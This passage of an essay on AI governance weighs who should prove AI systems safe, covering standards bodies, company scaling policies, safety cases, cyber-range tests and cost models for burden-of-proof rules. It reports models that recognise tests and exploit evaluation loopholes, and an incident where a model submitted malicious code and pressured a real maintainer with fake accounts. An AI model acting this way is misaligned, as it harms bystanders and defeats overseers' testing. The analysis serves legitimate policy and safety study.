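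NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, is voluntary, and organisations can't be certified against it. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it lets each organisation decide how much risk is acceptable. But it recommends safely stopping development and deployment where "catastrophic risks are present", until the organisation can manage them. It sets no rule for proving whether such risks are present, so a developer can carry on if it thinks a catastrophe is implausible or if it hasn't looked for the risk.

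NIST has also tried to make it easier to take part in writing standards. In its "zero drafts" project, NIST collects public suggestions, writes an early draft and gives it to a standards body as a starting point. Someone who cannot attend years of meetings may still influence the text, though only at the beginning.

### Company frameworks

Most company frameworks go back to a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies promised to publish thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, note that companies often use tests of a model's capabilities for these thresholds, which can build in an unstated tolerance for risk. They recommend that companies set thresholds together with outsiders and leave wide safety margins, and that developers have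 incentives to demonstrate safety affirmatively.

Anthropic applied one of the strictest defaults when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its Responsible Scaling Policy called for stronger safeguards, known as ASL-3, if a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but said it could no longer clearly rule it out, as it had for earlier models, and so applied the safeguards. In a trial about acquiring biological weapons, participants with the model scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet, which was close enough to the policy's threshold to worry the company but was not conclusive.

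Under the policy then in force, Anthropic had to treat a model as having passed a threshold if it could not show that the model was below it. Anyone at the company who wanted lighter safeguards therefore bore the burden of persuasion. This rule was practical because the extra restrictions on use covered a narrow set of topics and Anthropic could still sell the model. Following it would have been much harder if the default had been to withhold the model altogether. OpenAI made a similar choice two months later, when it treated ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology without definitive evidence that the system would help a novice cause severe harm.

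In February 2026, the third version of Anthropic's policy dropped the earlier promise to pause if the company's safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. The new version separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and commits the company to regular reports on overall risk, with outside review in some cases. Anthropic argued that a pause by one careful developer could leave less careful ones in the lead, and that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. The second argument is awkward, because a default rule is most useful when tests are inconclusive. A company can also abandon its own default when following it becomes expensive, while a developer bound by a statute cannot.

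OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) introduces safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. The duty to show safety therefore begins when staff start to rely on the model, which is earlier than under the EU's rules. But OpenAI's own reviewers judge the argument. The company's April 2025 framework also allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

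| Regime | Who produces evidence | Who must be persuaded | To what standard | If evidence is missing | Who may object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU high-risk systems** (duties from December 2027) | Provider | Usually the provider itself; an authority on request | Compliance with the Act, presumed where a listed standard covers it | Sale is unlawful; an authority can order withdrawal | Anyone, about a product; governments and Parliament, about a standard |
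| **EU general-purpose models with systemic risk** | Developer | AI Office, often after release | Under the Code, risks acceptable by criteria set in advance | Demands for information, restrictions or fines | Scientific panel; companies that build on the model |
| **California SB 53** | Large developer | Nobody before release | Framework published and followed | Fine of up to $1 million per violation | Attorney general can sue; employees can report risks |
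| **New York RAISE Act** (from January 2027) | Large developer | Nobody before release | Framework published | Fine of up to $1 million for a first violation | State authorities |
| **Illinois SB 315** (from January 2027) | Large developer | Independent auditor, yearly from 2028 | Framework published; annual audit | Breach of state law | State authorities |
| **White House Accord** | Six signatories | External auditor and board committee | The company's own controls work | No legal penalty | No formal route for outsiders |
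| **Federal vetting before release** | Developers who volunteer | Federal government | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| **ISO/IEC 42001** | Organisation seeking a certificate | Certification auditor | Management system meets the standard | No certificate | National bodies, about the text |
| **NIST framework** | Organisation using it | The organisation itself | Its own tolerance for risk | Nothing | Anyone, by commenting on drafts |
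| **Anthropic, May 2025 rule** | Anthropic | Anthropic's leadership | Capability clearly ruled out | Stronger safeguards apply | No binding route for outsiders |
| **OpenAI since November 2026** | OpenAI | OpenAI's reviewers | Evidence-based argument that the use is acceptably safe | The model should not move to the next stage | No binding route for outsiders |

### Who sits on the committees

A right to object does little for someone who cannot attend the meetings or test the product. In a January 2025 report, Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, identified 143 members of JTC 21. About 55% worked for companies or consultancies, and about 9% came from civil society.

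The group is a critic of the process, and the figures don't show how anyone argued or voted. Companies know the most about building AI systems, so some imbalance is expected. National standards bodies cast the votes, and a company's engineer may want a stricter test than a civil servant does. But the imbalance affects which problems participants raise, and a committee usually examines a hazard only when a participant raises it.

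A complaint to the European Ombudsman is about how the Commission handled questions about JTC 21, including the transparency rules for CEN and CENELEC and the diversity of the committee's experts. Slides from the Council of the European Union mention a special task group that helps more kinds of stakeholder take part. This help is useful, but participants still have to do the work of reviewing drafts. In May 2026 the drafts on risk management, cybersecurity and logging went out for enquiry. A large company can give each draft to a different specialist, but a consumer group with one employee working on AI would have had to read all three, find the faults and persuade a national body to raise them, knowing that the committee might leave the group's comments for the next version.

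Thirteen independent experts led the drafting of the Code of Practice, and more than a thousand people and organisations contributed. The experts decided which comments to accept, so participants did not have to win a vote. The companies that would have to follow the Code also had their own meetings with the experts.

Giving people access to models is harder than giving them a seat at a meeting. Someone who objects to a proposed limit on dangerous virology skills may need to run unreleased models without their usual safeguards. Only the developer and a few chosen evaluators can do that.

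## Should AI developers have to show that their systems are safe?

Partly because outsiders can seldom examine an unreleased model, several researchers think that its developer should have to convince a regulator that it is safe enough, and should not release it otherwise. Their argument has five premises:

1. An advanced AI system could cause severe harm.
2. Its developer knows more about it than anyone else does.
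3. The developer profits from the release, while other people bear much of the risk.
4. The developer can produce evidence that the system is safe.
5. The cost of doing so, including any delay, is bearable.

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) turns this argument into a procedure. A regulator lists the risks and sets the highest acceptable probability for each. The developer must show that its activities keep each risk below that limit. The paper's illustrative limits include 1 in 100,000 for a major security crisis caused by AI-enabled biological weapons, and 1 in 1,000 for an unprecedented concentration of power. The approach is borrowed from industries such as nuclear energy, where a reactor's designer must show that core damage should occur less than once in 10,000 years.

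Affirmative safety puts the burden of persuasion on the developer, but a regulator would still have to choose a standard of proof. The limits also need a time period. If 1 in 100,000 is an annual figure, a developer that stays just under it for 30 years runs a total risk of about 1 in 3,300.

### Estimates that nobody can check

Few critics deny that an AI catastrophe would be severe. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that nobody can estimate its probability well enough to justify a policy. Forecasters can defend a probability by citing similar past events, by deriving it from a theory, or by asking people to trust their judgement. Astronomers can combine the first two for asteroids, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. Human extinction caused by AI has no close precedent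 and no adequate theory, so forecasters can only ask people to trust their judgement.

Estimates of the risk from AI differ widely, even among experts. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, participants spent months trying to persuade each other. Afterwards, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median among people with strong forecasting records was 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, and another quarter said 0.25% or less.

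Track records don't show whom to believe either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability, and another who is just as good except that they never give a figure below 1%. With a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to tell from their scores which was better. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore put the burden of evidence on people who want to restrict AI development. They think a state should not limit freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject.

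This is a serious problem for numerical limits, because a developer can't show that a risk is below 1 in 100,000 without the kind of estimate that Narayanan and Kapoor distrust. Raman and colleagues, who favour affirmative safety, accept that estimates for new kinds of catastrophe may give a very broad range instead of a clear line.

But unreliable estimates don't determine who should bear the burden of proof. If nobody can tell whether a risk is 3% or 0.003%, whoever bears the burden will lose, so the choice needs another justification. Narayanan and Kapoor appeal to liberty, but people who never agreed to the risk can do the same. A company that releases a risky model exposes them to that risk based on its own controversial belief that the model is safe.

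The objection is also weaker against safeguards with small downsides, which can be worth adopting across a wide range of probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor support policies that would help on balance even if the risk were negligible. Their argument is mainly about extinction. For smaller disasters, such as an attack on a company's computer network, researchers can at least measure whether a model has the skills to cause one.

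### Whether evidence or rules should come first

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety, saying that the state's approach had to rest on empirical evidence and science. That year Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors made the more careful argument that if policymakers adopt "highly committal" policies, the evidence for the risks behind them should meet a high standard. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in *Science* in 2025, Bommasani and colleagues also asked how policy could speed up the production of evidence.

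The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts too early may entrench measures that don't work, and one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) replies that the available evidence is biased. Companies disclose information selectively. After its Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023, for example, Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers also learn more about harms that are easy to measure. A dangerous system can also have a good record until it fails. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on its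 tenth.

Companies have a reason not to write dangers down. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning engineers that if they email a supervisor about a design flaw, an opposing lawyer could use the email in court. If no law requires a company to document risks, not documenting them may be the safest legal choice.

Casper and colleagues also compare demands for more evidence about AI with the campaigns that tobacco and fossil fuel companies ran to delay regulation. They add that the 2024 article did not disclose the industry affiliations of five of its seventeen authors. Those affiliations affect how much readers should trust the authors' judgement. The historical comparison is weaker evidence because it includes only dangers that turned out to be real, and an industry whose product is safe will also say that there is no evidence against it.

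Casper and colleagues more usefully distinguish *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from *process* regulation, which limits how they do it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but think it is a reason to adopt process rules now, because these produce evidence. They list 15 such measures, including model registration, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. In February 2025 the United States had fully adopted only one of them, a government AI institute. States have since adopted others, including California's rules on incident reports and whistleblowers.

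The two camps therefore nearly agree on process rules, but those rules don't require developers to show that their systems are safe. A law that makes a developer submit a risk assessment is a process rule, though it is as restrictive as a substantive rule if a regulator can block the release because the assessment is unconvincing.

The premise about information has the same limitation. It is a strong reason to make developers hand over what they know, but after that the regulator could bear the burden of persuasion. In *Schaffer*, the parents bore that burden partly because they could see the school's records. The developer would still have some advantage, since its staff know which tests they decided not to run.

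The developer's profit is a good reason to have someone else decide whether to release a model. It is a weaker reason to resolve doubts against release, because users may gain far more from the model than the developer does, and they would lose that benefit if it were withheld. The case for making non-release the default depends on the first premise, especially on whether releasing a dangerous system would be much worse than holding back a safe one.

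### How a safety case works

A developer that bears the burden of persuasion needs a way to present its evidence, and the usual proposal is a safety case. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into an objective, an argument, supporting evidence, and the scope within which the argument holds. The reviewer assumes that the system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise. The developer has to explain why its test results mean that the system is safe enough, even if it ran the best tests available.

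Safety cases became common after industrial accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Companies in sectors such as energy and transport had followed detailed design rules. Critics said these rules did not encourage companies to think about the safety of the whole system. In some industries, including nuclear power, a regulator must now approve a safety case before a company can build or operate a plant.

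Suppose a company wants to sell a coding assistant and has to show that a criminal could not use it to take over a small firm's computer network. A simple safety case might look like this:

| Part | What the company writes | A possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| **Claim** | The assistant can't take over a small firm's network without expert help. | A tester gets it to do so. |
| **Argument** | A takeover requires about 30 steps, and the assistant gets stuck before the end. | Attackers could take a shorter route. |
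| **Evidence** | The assistant failed in all ten attempts on a simulated network. | Ten attempts are too few, and more computing time might have helped. |
| **Scope** | The case covers this version for one year. | The company updates the assistant after a month. |

The tester's success rebuts the claim, while the other defeaters undercut the support for it. The point about ten attempts is strong because an assistant that succeeded 26% of the time would still fail ten times in a row in about one series out of 20. The company could respond by running more attempts or by claiming only that success is unlikely.

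Setting out the argument this way shows a reviewer where to look for mistakes. According to Buhl and colleagues, safety cases are most suitable when detailed rules are hard to write and soon become outdated, and when developers know much more than regulators. Safety cases also suit industries with high risks and a few companies that can afford the work. Buhl and colleagues think most of these conditions probably hold for the most advanced AI. They are less sure that the risk is high, because experts disagree, but they think high risk is hard to rule out for future systems.

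### The Nimrod and Leveson's critique

A safety case can look complete and still miss the most important danger. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Its manufacturer and the Ministry of Defence had recently prepared a safety case for the Nimrod fleet. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that leaking or overflowing fuel had probably touched a very hot pipe, a hazard that the safety case had badly underestimated.

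The inquiry found that the people responsible had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years. They treated the safety case largely as paperwork to confirm this and left many hazards unresolved. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep the method but with shorter documents that concentrated on the main risks. He suggested calling them "risk cases" so that people would not start by assuming safety.

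Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, thinks the problem lies partly in the method. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argues that people who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't, which psychologists call confirmation bias. She wants engineers to look for ways the system could be unsafe.

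Her critique complicates the argument for putting the burden of persuasion on the developer. That burden gives the developer a reason to study its system, but also a reason to stop once it has enough favourable results. One remedy is to pay an independent team to look for defeaters and to publish those that the developer couldn't answer. Buhl and colleagues recommend independent review, but admit that reviewing a safety case well is difficult. They also report that most practitioners consider safety cases effective, although there is little empirical evidence either way. The practitioners' opinion is weak support, since the people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case were also confident.

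### What tests can prove

Most of the evidence in an AI safety case would come from tests of how a model behaves. The first limit of these tests is the number needed to rule out rare failures. The scan-reading system needed a trial of about 3,000 patients to check for mistakes as rare as 1 in 1,000. Showing that a model fails no more than once in 100,000 uses would take about 300,000 tests without a failure. Even these tests would show only how likely the model is to fail in a single use, while millions of people may use it many times.

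Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case uses an even stricter limit as an illustration. It treats a risk as unacceptable if there is at least a one in ten million chance per year of an event that kills 1,000 people or more. No feasible number of tests could show directly that a system meets this limit, so the developer would have to argue from what the model is unable to do or what its safeguards prevent.

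A second limit is that some models can tell when they are being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so developers could miss dangerous capabilities before release. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test will produce the same good test results as a safe one.

Suppose a model passes all 1,000 of its tests. If the tests resemble real use, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. If the model recognised 950 of them as tests and behaved unusually well in those, only 50 results are informative, and the 95% limit rises to almost 6%. The developer usually doesn't know how many tests the model recognised, or which ones.

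A testing accident in July 2026 illustrates the problem. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was comparing two simulated computer networks in 122 runs with seven models. In one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute had turned off the model's cyber safeguards and given it internet access. It reported that no harm resulted.

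The institute later replayed the scenario and reported the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). Telling the model that the target was a real and unrelated person did not make it attack less often, although the same model, when asked separately, often answered that such an attack would be harmful. A developer that relied on those answers as evidence of safety would have been wrong. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but also stated more often that they were in a test. They may be safer or better at recognising tests, and the lower attack rate doesn't show which.

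Examining a model's internal workings could help developers show that it is safe. Wasil and colleagues suggest giving a developer perhaps 100 models that behave identically, some of which researchers have trained to disregard instructions when nobody is watching. The developer would have to identify these using only tools that examine the models' internal workings. If it could do so reliably, the same tools would provide useful evidence about a new model. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues knew of no case in which research on models' internal workings had meaningfully strengthened an argument for safety.

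AI developers also can't simply copy the way aviation engineers certify software. For the most critical aircraft software, engineers must trace every line of code to a written requirement and test every requirement. Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, explains that this doesn't work for AI, because a model's behaviour comes from training and nobody can trace it to particular requirements. Tests are therefore more important for AI than for ordinary software, and their weaknesses are harder to make up for.

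Tests are still useful. A failed test can be strong evidence of danger, though passing one is usually weaker evidence of safety. The fourth premise is therefore most plausible for models that clearly lack a dangerous skill. For example, a developer needs few tests to show that a model can't write a working program, and such a model is not going to take over a company's network.

### Eight months of cyber tests

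Such evidence of inability may not hold for long. The AI Security Institute tests whether models can attack simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, without human help. One range, "The Last Ones", represents a small, weakly defended network. An attacker has to complete 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's model was the first to complete all 32. The institute warned that it could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

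| 2026 | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **April** | Claude Mythos Preview | Completes "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts; fails on a second range, "Cooling Tower" |
| **May** | A newer version of Claude Mythos Preview | Completes "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 |
| **December** | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Complete "Zero Energy", a range with stronger defences, in every finished run |

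The AI Security Institute built Zero Energy without planting a way in, so the models had to find their own. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, the quickest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

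At the start of April, the idea that an AI model could break into a hardened network without human help was speculative in the sense used here, because there was a plausible mechanism but nobody had publicly demonstrated it. By 1 December the institute had demonstrated it repeatedly in a simulation. These tests showed an ability to cause harm rather than actual harm. The models had their safeguards switched off, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

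Another test suggests that the models still had limits in September. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security evaluation company Irregular, used challenges built around real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard ones, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". A developer with a choice of tests could have presented either the failures or the successes.

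AI cyber capability has advanced faster than the AI Security Institute expected. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and the next two leading models beat both trends. Some models succeeded so often on the longest tasks that the institute could hardly measure their limits. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that the institute had expected Zero Energy to last "for a lot longer". Narayanan and Kapoor consider forecasts of test results more feasible than forecasts of extinction, and they are probably right, but even forecasts of cyber test results underestimated the pace of progress.

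Standards committees are slower. Under the ISO/IEC rules, the ballot on a new proposal, the comments on the committee draft and the vote on the full draft normally take 32 weeks together. If a committee had opened its first ballot when the April results appeared, those three steps alone would have lasted until about when the December results came out. A committee that required a demonstrated attack on a hardened network before starting work would only now be starting.

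People who want evidence before regulation can also find support in these results. A public institute discovered the capability by testing the models itself, before any known disaster, and could warn others. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded by urging organisations to reassess their resilience (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). That is what a policy of generating evidence should achieve. But a power company may need more than the eight months that such a warning provides to replace its old equipment.

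The results show how quickly a safety case can expire. Claude Mythos Preview doubled its success rate on "The Last Ones" between two versions released under the same name. A safety case that relied on the first version's failure at "Cooling Tower" would have been out of date within weeks. Aviation has a rule for a similar problem with the software tools engineers use in certification. Zietsman explains that if the conditions of use change, the old approval lapses unless the applicant shows that it still applies. An AI safety case could lapse in the same way whenever the developer updates its model.

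OpenAI now has to argue that its safeguards will stop people from using its strongest models to break into hardened networks, since it can no longer argue that the models lack the skill. The claim about safeguards is harder to support, because a single way round them can disprove it.

### Whether the burden would be a ban

Buhl and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of future systems with much more dangerous capabilities. Critics are therefore right that placing a strict burden of persuasion on developers would in effect ban such systems from the market until researchers found better methods.

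Some supporters would accept that result and say that a model should stay in the laboratory if nobody can tell whether it would help people make biological weapons. But society would then lose the good the model could have done in the meantime, such as helping to find new medicines, and that loss could be very large. Premise 5 is hard to defend if it covers only the price of tests and documents. American drug law is a mixed precedent, since companies continued to develop drugs after 1962 but brought far fewer new ones to market.

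A regulator can reduce this problem by allowing narrower safety claims. If a developer can't show that a model with strong hacking skills is safe for the public, it might still be able to show that 50 vetted security teams can safely use it on their own networks. The developer could then collect evidence from their use and apply for a wider release. This works less well if the danger is that the model will act against instructions or that someone will steal it, since limiting the number of users would not remove those risks.

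The burden could also favour large companies, which can pay for specialists and long reports. Buhl and colleagues expect it to cover only a few well-funded developers, and Casper and colleagues note that leading companies have already promised to do much of the work. Laws can exempt small developers by covering only models trained with more than a set amount of computing, but this is a poor measure of risk because a small company may produce a dangerous model cheaply and a large model may be harmless.

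Public bodies could also help smaller companies by building tests that every developer can use. The cost of producing evidence then need not depend much on the size of the company. For the Zero Energy cyber range, the difficult part was the design, which the institute had already done. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on it cost $168, so 12 such runs would cost roughly $2,000. Public bodies would have to keep the details of their tests secret, though, or developers could train their models to pass.

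Even with public tests, developers who let anyone download their models would find it harder to show that those models are safe. Users can remove a downloaded model's safeguards, so the developer can't rely on those safeguards in a safety case and has to show that the model lacks the dangerous skill. Fewer models will meet that standard as they improve. Narayanan and Kapoor give restrictions on open releases as an example of a policy that burdens some groups more than others. Here the extra burden would fall on developers who release their models openly, whatever the developer's size.

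Regulators would also need more expertise. Checking whether a developer followed a specific rule is often simple, but judging a safety case requires someone who can spot a hazard it leaves out or notice that a model may have recognised that it was being tested. Buhl and colleagues warn that regulators could come to depend on the industry for this knowledge. A regulator without such reviewers could approve a weak case because it looks thorough, as happened with the Nimrod, or reject a sound one because its staff cannot tell that it is sound.

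## Four burden rules applied to one AI safety clause

Making developers prove that their systems are safe is only one way to divide the burden of proof. A standards committee has at least three others, and they can lead to very different results for the same text. Suppose a committee is considering this clause, which is invented:

> A developer shall not release a model that correctly answers more than 60% of the questions in the virology test unless the model's safeguards against misuse have passed testing by an independent laboratory.

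Specialists at the laboratory spend 200 hours trying to get the model to help them make a dangerous virus. The safeguards pass if the specialists do not get that help.

A developer objects that nobody has ever used a model to cause this kind of harm, and that the tests cost too much. A safety group objects that the tests cannot show what they are supposed to show. For example, suppose an attacker would need 1,000 hours, on average, to find a way past the safeguards. Specialists who work for 200 hours would miss it about 82% of the time, but if 100 attackers spent 40 hours each, there would be about a 98% chance that at least one would find it.

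### Which objection succeeds

Under a rule of *proof of harm*, the clause's supporters must convince the committee that releasing these models with untested safeguards would more likely than not cause serious harm. Nobody has observed such harm, so the developer's point about the record succeeds, the supporters fail, and developers go on releasing models without the tests. The safety group's objection that the tests show little also helps the developer, although the group wants the opposite result, because it weakens the case for requiring them.

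Under *proof of safety*, a developer must convince the committee that a model above 60% is safe to release. This turns a clause meant to require tests into something close to a ban. The safety group's objection now succeeds, because if a pass is weak evidence and the developer has nothing better, the model can't be released. The clean record doesn't help much because models this capable are new, and the cost of the tests is irrelevant because the rule is only about safety.

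Under a *split burden*, the supporters must first produce a credible concern, for example by citing an experiment like Anthropic's bioweapons trial of Claude Opus 4. The developers must then answer it. They could do so with detailed accounts showing that the tests would cost more than they could plausibly save. Pointing out that the harm has never happened would not answer evidence that it could.

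The safety group has also raised a credible concern about the tests, and the clause's supporters must answer it. They could plant ten known weaknesses in a copy of the safeguards and accept a laboratory's results only if its specialists find at least nine. If that satisfies the committee, it adopts the clause with this requirement added.

Under a *provisional clause*, the committee adopts the text for two years. Neither objection blocks it, but a review considers both. Laboratories report what the tests cost and how many planted weaknesses they found, and developers report attempts at misuse. The clause expires unless the committee examines this evidence and votes to keep it. A provisional measure under Article 5.7 of the SPS Agreement is similar but has no fixed deadline.

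### What the mistakes cost

The following figures are illustrative and cover six years:

- If the danger is real, models with untested safeguards cause $10 billion of damage a year. If it isn't, they cause none.
- The tests cost $100 million a year, including delays to releases, and prevent half the damage.
- Holding the models back costs $2 billion a year in lost benefits and prevents all the damage.
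- The provisional clause also needs a study that costs $100 million. If the danger is not real, the clause expires after two years. If the danger is real, there is a 90% chance that the committee keeps the clause and a 10% chance that it mistakenly lets it expire.

| Rule | Who must do what | Which objection succeeds | If evidence is missing | Cost if the danger is real | Cost if it is not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
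| **Proof of harm** | Supporters show that serious harm is likely | The developer's, about the record | No clause; models go on sale untested | $60 billion | Nothing |
| **Proof of safety** | Developers show that each model is safe | The safety group's | Models stay off the market | $12 billion | $12 billion |
| **Split burden** | Supporters produce a credible concern; developers answer it | The safety group's improves the tests; the developer's needs cost figures | No clause without a credible concern; the clause applies if nobody answers one | $30.6 billion | $0.6 billion |
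| **Provisional clause** | Laboratories and developers gather data; the committee reviews it | Neither at first; the review considers both | The clause applies for two years, then expires | $32.7 billion | $0.3 billion |

The $32.7 billion is an average. If the committee keeps the clause, the total is $30.7 billion, slightly more than under the split burden. If it lets the clause expire by mistake, four years of unprotected releases bring the total to $50.3 billion.

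The cheapest rule depends on how likely the danger is to be real. The next table gives the expected cost of each rule in billions of dollars. The last three rows keep the probability at 1 in 20 and change one other assumption.

| Assumptions | Proof of harm | Proof of safety | Split burden | Provisional clause | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1 in 200** | 0.3 | 12.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | Proof of harm |
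| **1 in 20** | 3.0 | 12.0 | 2.1 | 1.9 | Provisional clause |
| **1 in 5** | 12.0 | 12.0 | 6.6 | 6.8 | Split burden |
| **1 in 2** | 30.0 | 12.0 | 15.6 | 16.5 | Proof of safety |
| **Tests cost $1 billion a year** | 3.0 | 12.0 | 7.5 | 3.9 | Proof of harm |
| **Holding models back costs $200 million a year** | 3.0 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 1.9 | Proof of safety |
| **Tests prevent only 5% of the damage** | 3.0 | 12.0 | 3.5 | 3.2 | Proof of harm |

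With the original costs, the ranking changes at probabilities of about 1%, 13% and 38%. Members who put the probability at 2% or 10% would therefore all choose the provisional clause. The split burden costs almost the same as the provisional clause across most of the range, so the choice between them should depend less on the probability than on how easily someone could abuse each rule.

The developer's complaint about cost matters more than its point about the record. If the tests really cost $1 billion a year, the committee should reject the clause at a probability of 1 in 20, even though the danger might be real. The developer has the accounts, so it is fair to expect it to produce them.

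The safety group's objection can also support a conclusion the group would not like. If the tests prevent only 5% of the damage, the threshold *C*/(*eH*) for a permanent clause rises from 2% to 20%. A probability of 1 in 20 is below that threshold, so the committee would do better to have no clause than to require such weak tests. The group would have to show either that better tests are possible or that holding models back costs much less than $2 billion a year. The cost could be that low if an older model, already on sale, does nearly everything the new one can.

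These calculations assume that a committee never reconsiders the clause after rejecting it. In practice, an early attack would provide the missing proof, and the committee might then adopt the clause. That would reduce the damage that results from requiring proof of harm if there were many small attacks, but not if one attack did most of the damage.

### Provisional standards that already exist

ISO and IEC committees can publish two types of document before they are ready for a full standard. One, the *Technical Specification*, covers work that is still developing or on which immediate agreement isn't possible. According to ISO, committees publish Technical Specifications for immediate use and to collect feedback. They can also publish one when a draft standard has failed its vote.

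A *Publicly Available Specification* meets an urgent market need. The OECD (2016) says both types reflect weaker consensus than an International Standard.

Technical Specifications and Publicly Available Specifications are both easier to pass than International Standards. A Technical Specification needs approval from two-thirds of the P-members voting, but has no limit of a quarter on the share of all votes that can be negative. A Publicly Available Specification needs only a simple majority. If all 20 P-members of a committee voted, the invented clause would need 11 votes in favor to pass as a Publicly Available Specification and 14 to pass as a Technical Specification.

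They also end differently. Under the 2026 rules, ISO/IEC committees must review the first edition of a Technical Specification within five years. They can then confirm it as often as they like, for up to 12 years each time, so it can remain a Technical Specification indefinitely. The European body CEN starts reviewing its own Technical Specifications three years after publication or the last confirmation, according to its *Review of Technical Specifications*.

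A Publicly Available Specification lasts at most six years. By then the committee must convert it into another type of document, or ISO and IEC withdraw it automatically. This rule is close to the provisional clause, but a committee could avoid withdrawal by converting the text into a Technical Specification, which has no final date.

Neither type requires anyone to gather evidence. The review should consider whether the document is out of date, and national bodies must have a way to collect outside feedback "if any". Developers could follow the invented clause for six years without reporting any test results, and the committee would know little more than when it started.

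The rules also allow competing specifications, as long as they don't conflict with an existing International Standard. If the safety clause passed, developers could try to publish a rival specification with easier tests. They could write it themselves, because a Publicly Available Specification can be a document that an outside organisation has already published. The committee's chair alone can put such a document to a vote.

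An ISO or IEC project can take three years, so a committee that wants to replace a two-year provisional clause with a full standard would have to start work before the clause had produced any evidence. Letting the committee extend the clause by a simple vote at the review would be more practical.

The IETF's equivalent is *Experimental* status, which it can give a protocol when people aren't confident that it works or is safe. Buyers may miss this caution, as they may miss the "Recommended: N" label on standalone ML-KEM.

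According to one message in *Proposed IESG Statement on the Conclusion of Experiments*, a 2012 email discussion, the IETF can close an experiment by replacing it with a standard or by publishing a document that ends it. Either step needs consensus, so the experiment stays open if nobody acts. Bonica (2012) had found nearly a dozen that someone should have closed, and wrote that the experimenter often moves on and leaves others to close the experiment. Dan (2012) added that many of the experiments' documents never stated clear goals, which makes it hard to describe the results.

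*IETF Experiments* (Bonica and Farrel, 2026) proposes that each experiment state an end date, what people will measure, what would count as success, and how the results will reach the IETF. It also calls for a way to switch an experiment off quickly if it causes trouble. The draft is an individual proposal, not IETF policy. It warns against using Experimental status to create a de facto standard without full IETF review. A provisional safety clause could also become a de facto standard without full review.

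A dispute over email shows that an experiment can settle an argument, though slowly. Sender Policy Framework (SPF) and Sender ID were two ways to check whether a mail server was allowed to send messages for a domain. People feared that using both would interfere with mail delivery. In 2006 the IESG had the IETF publish both as Experimental and asked people to observe them for two years. *Resolution of the Sender Policy Framework (SPF) and Sender ID Experiments* (Kucherawy, 2012) did not report the findings until six years later. SPF became a Proposed Standard in 2014, but the IETF did not move the Sender ID documents to Historic, its status for abandoned or outdated documents, until 2020.

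### How often provisional documents become permanent

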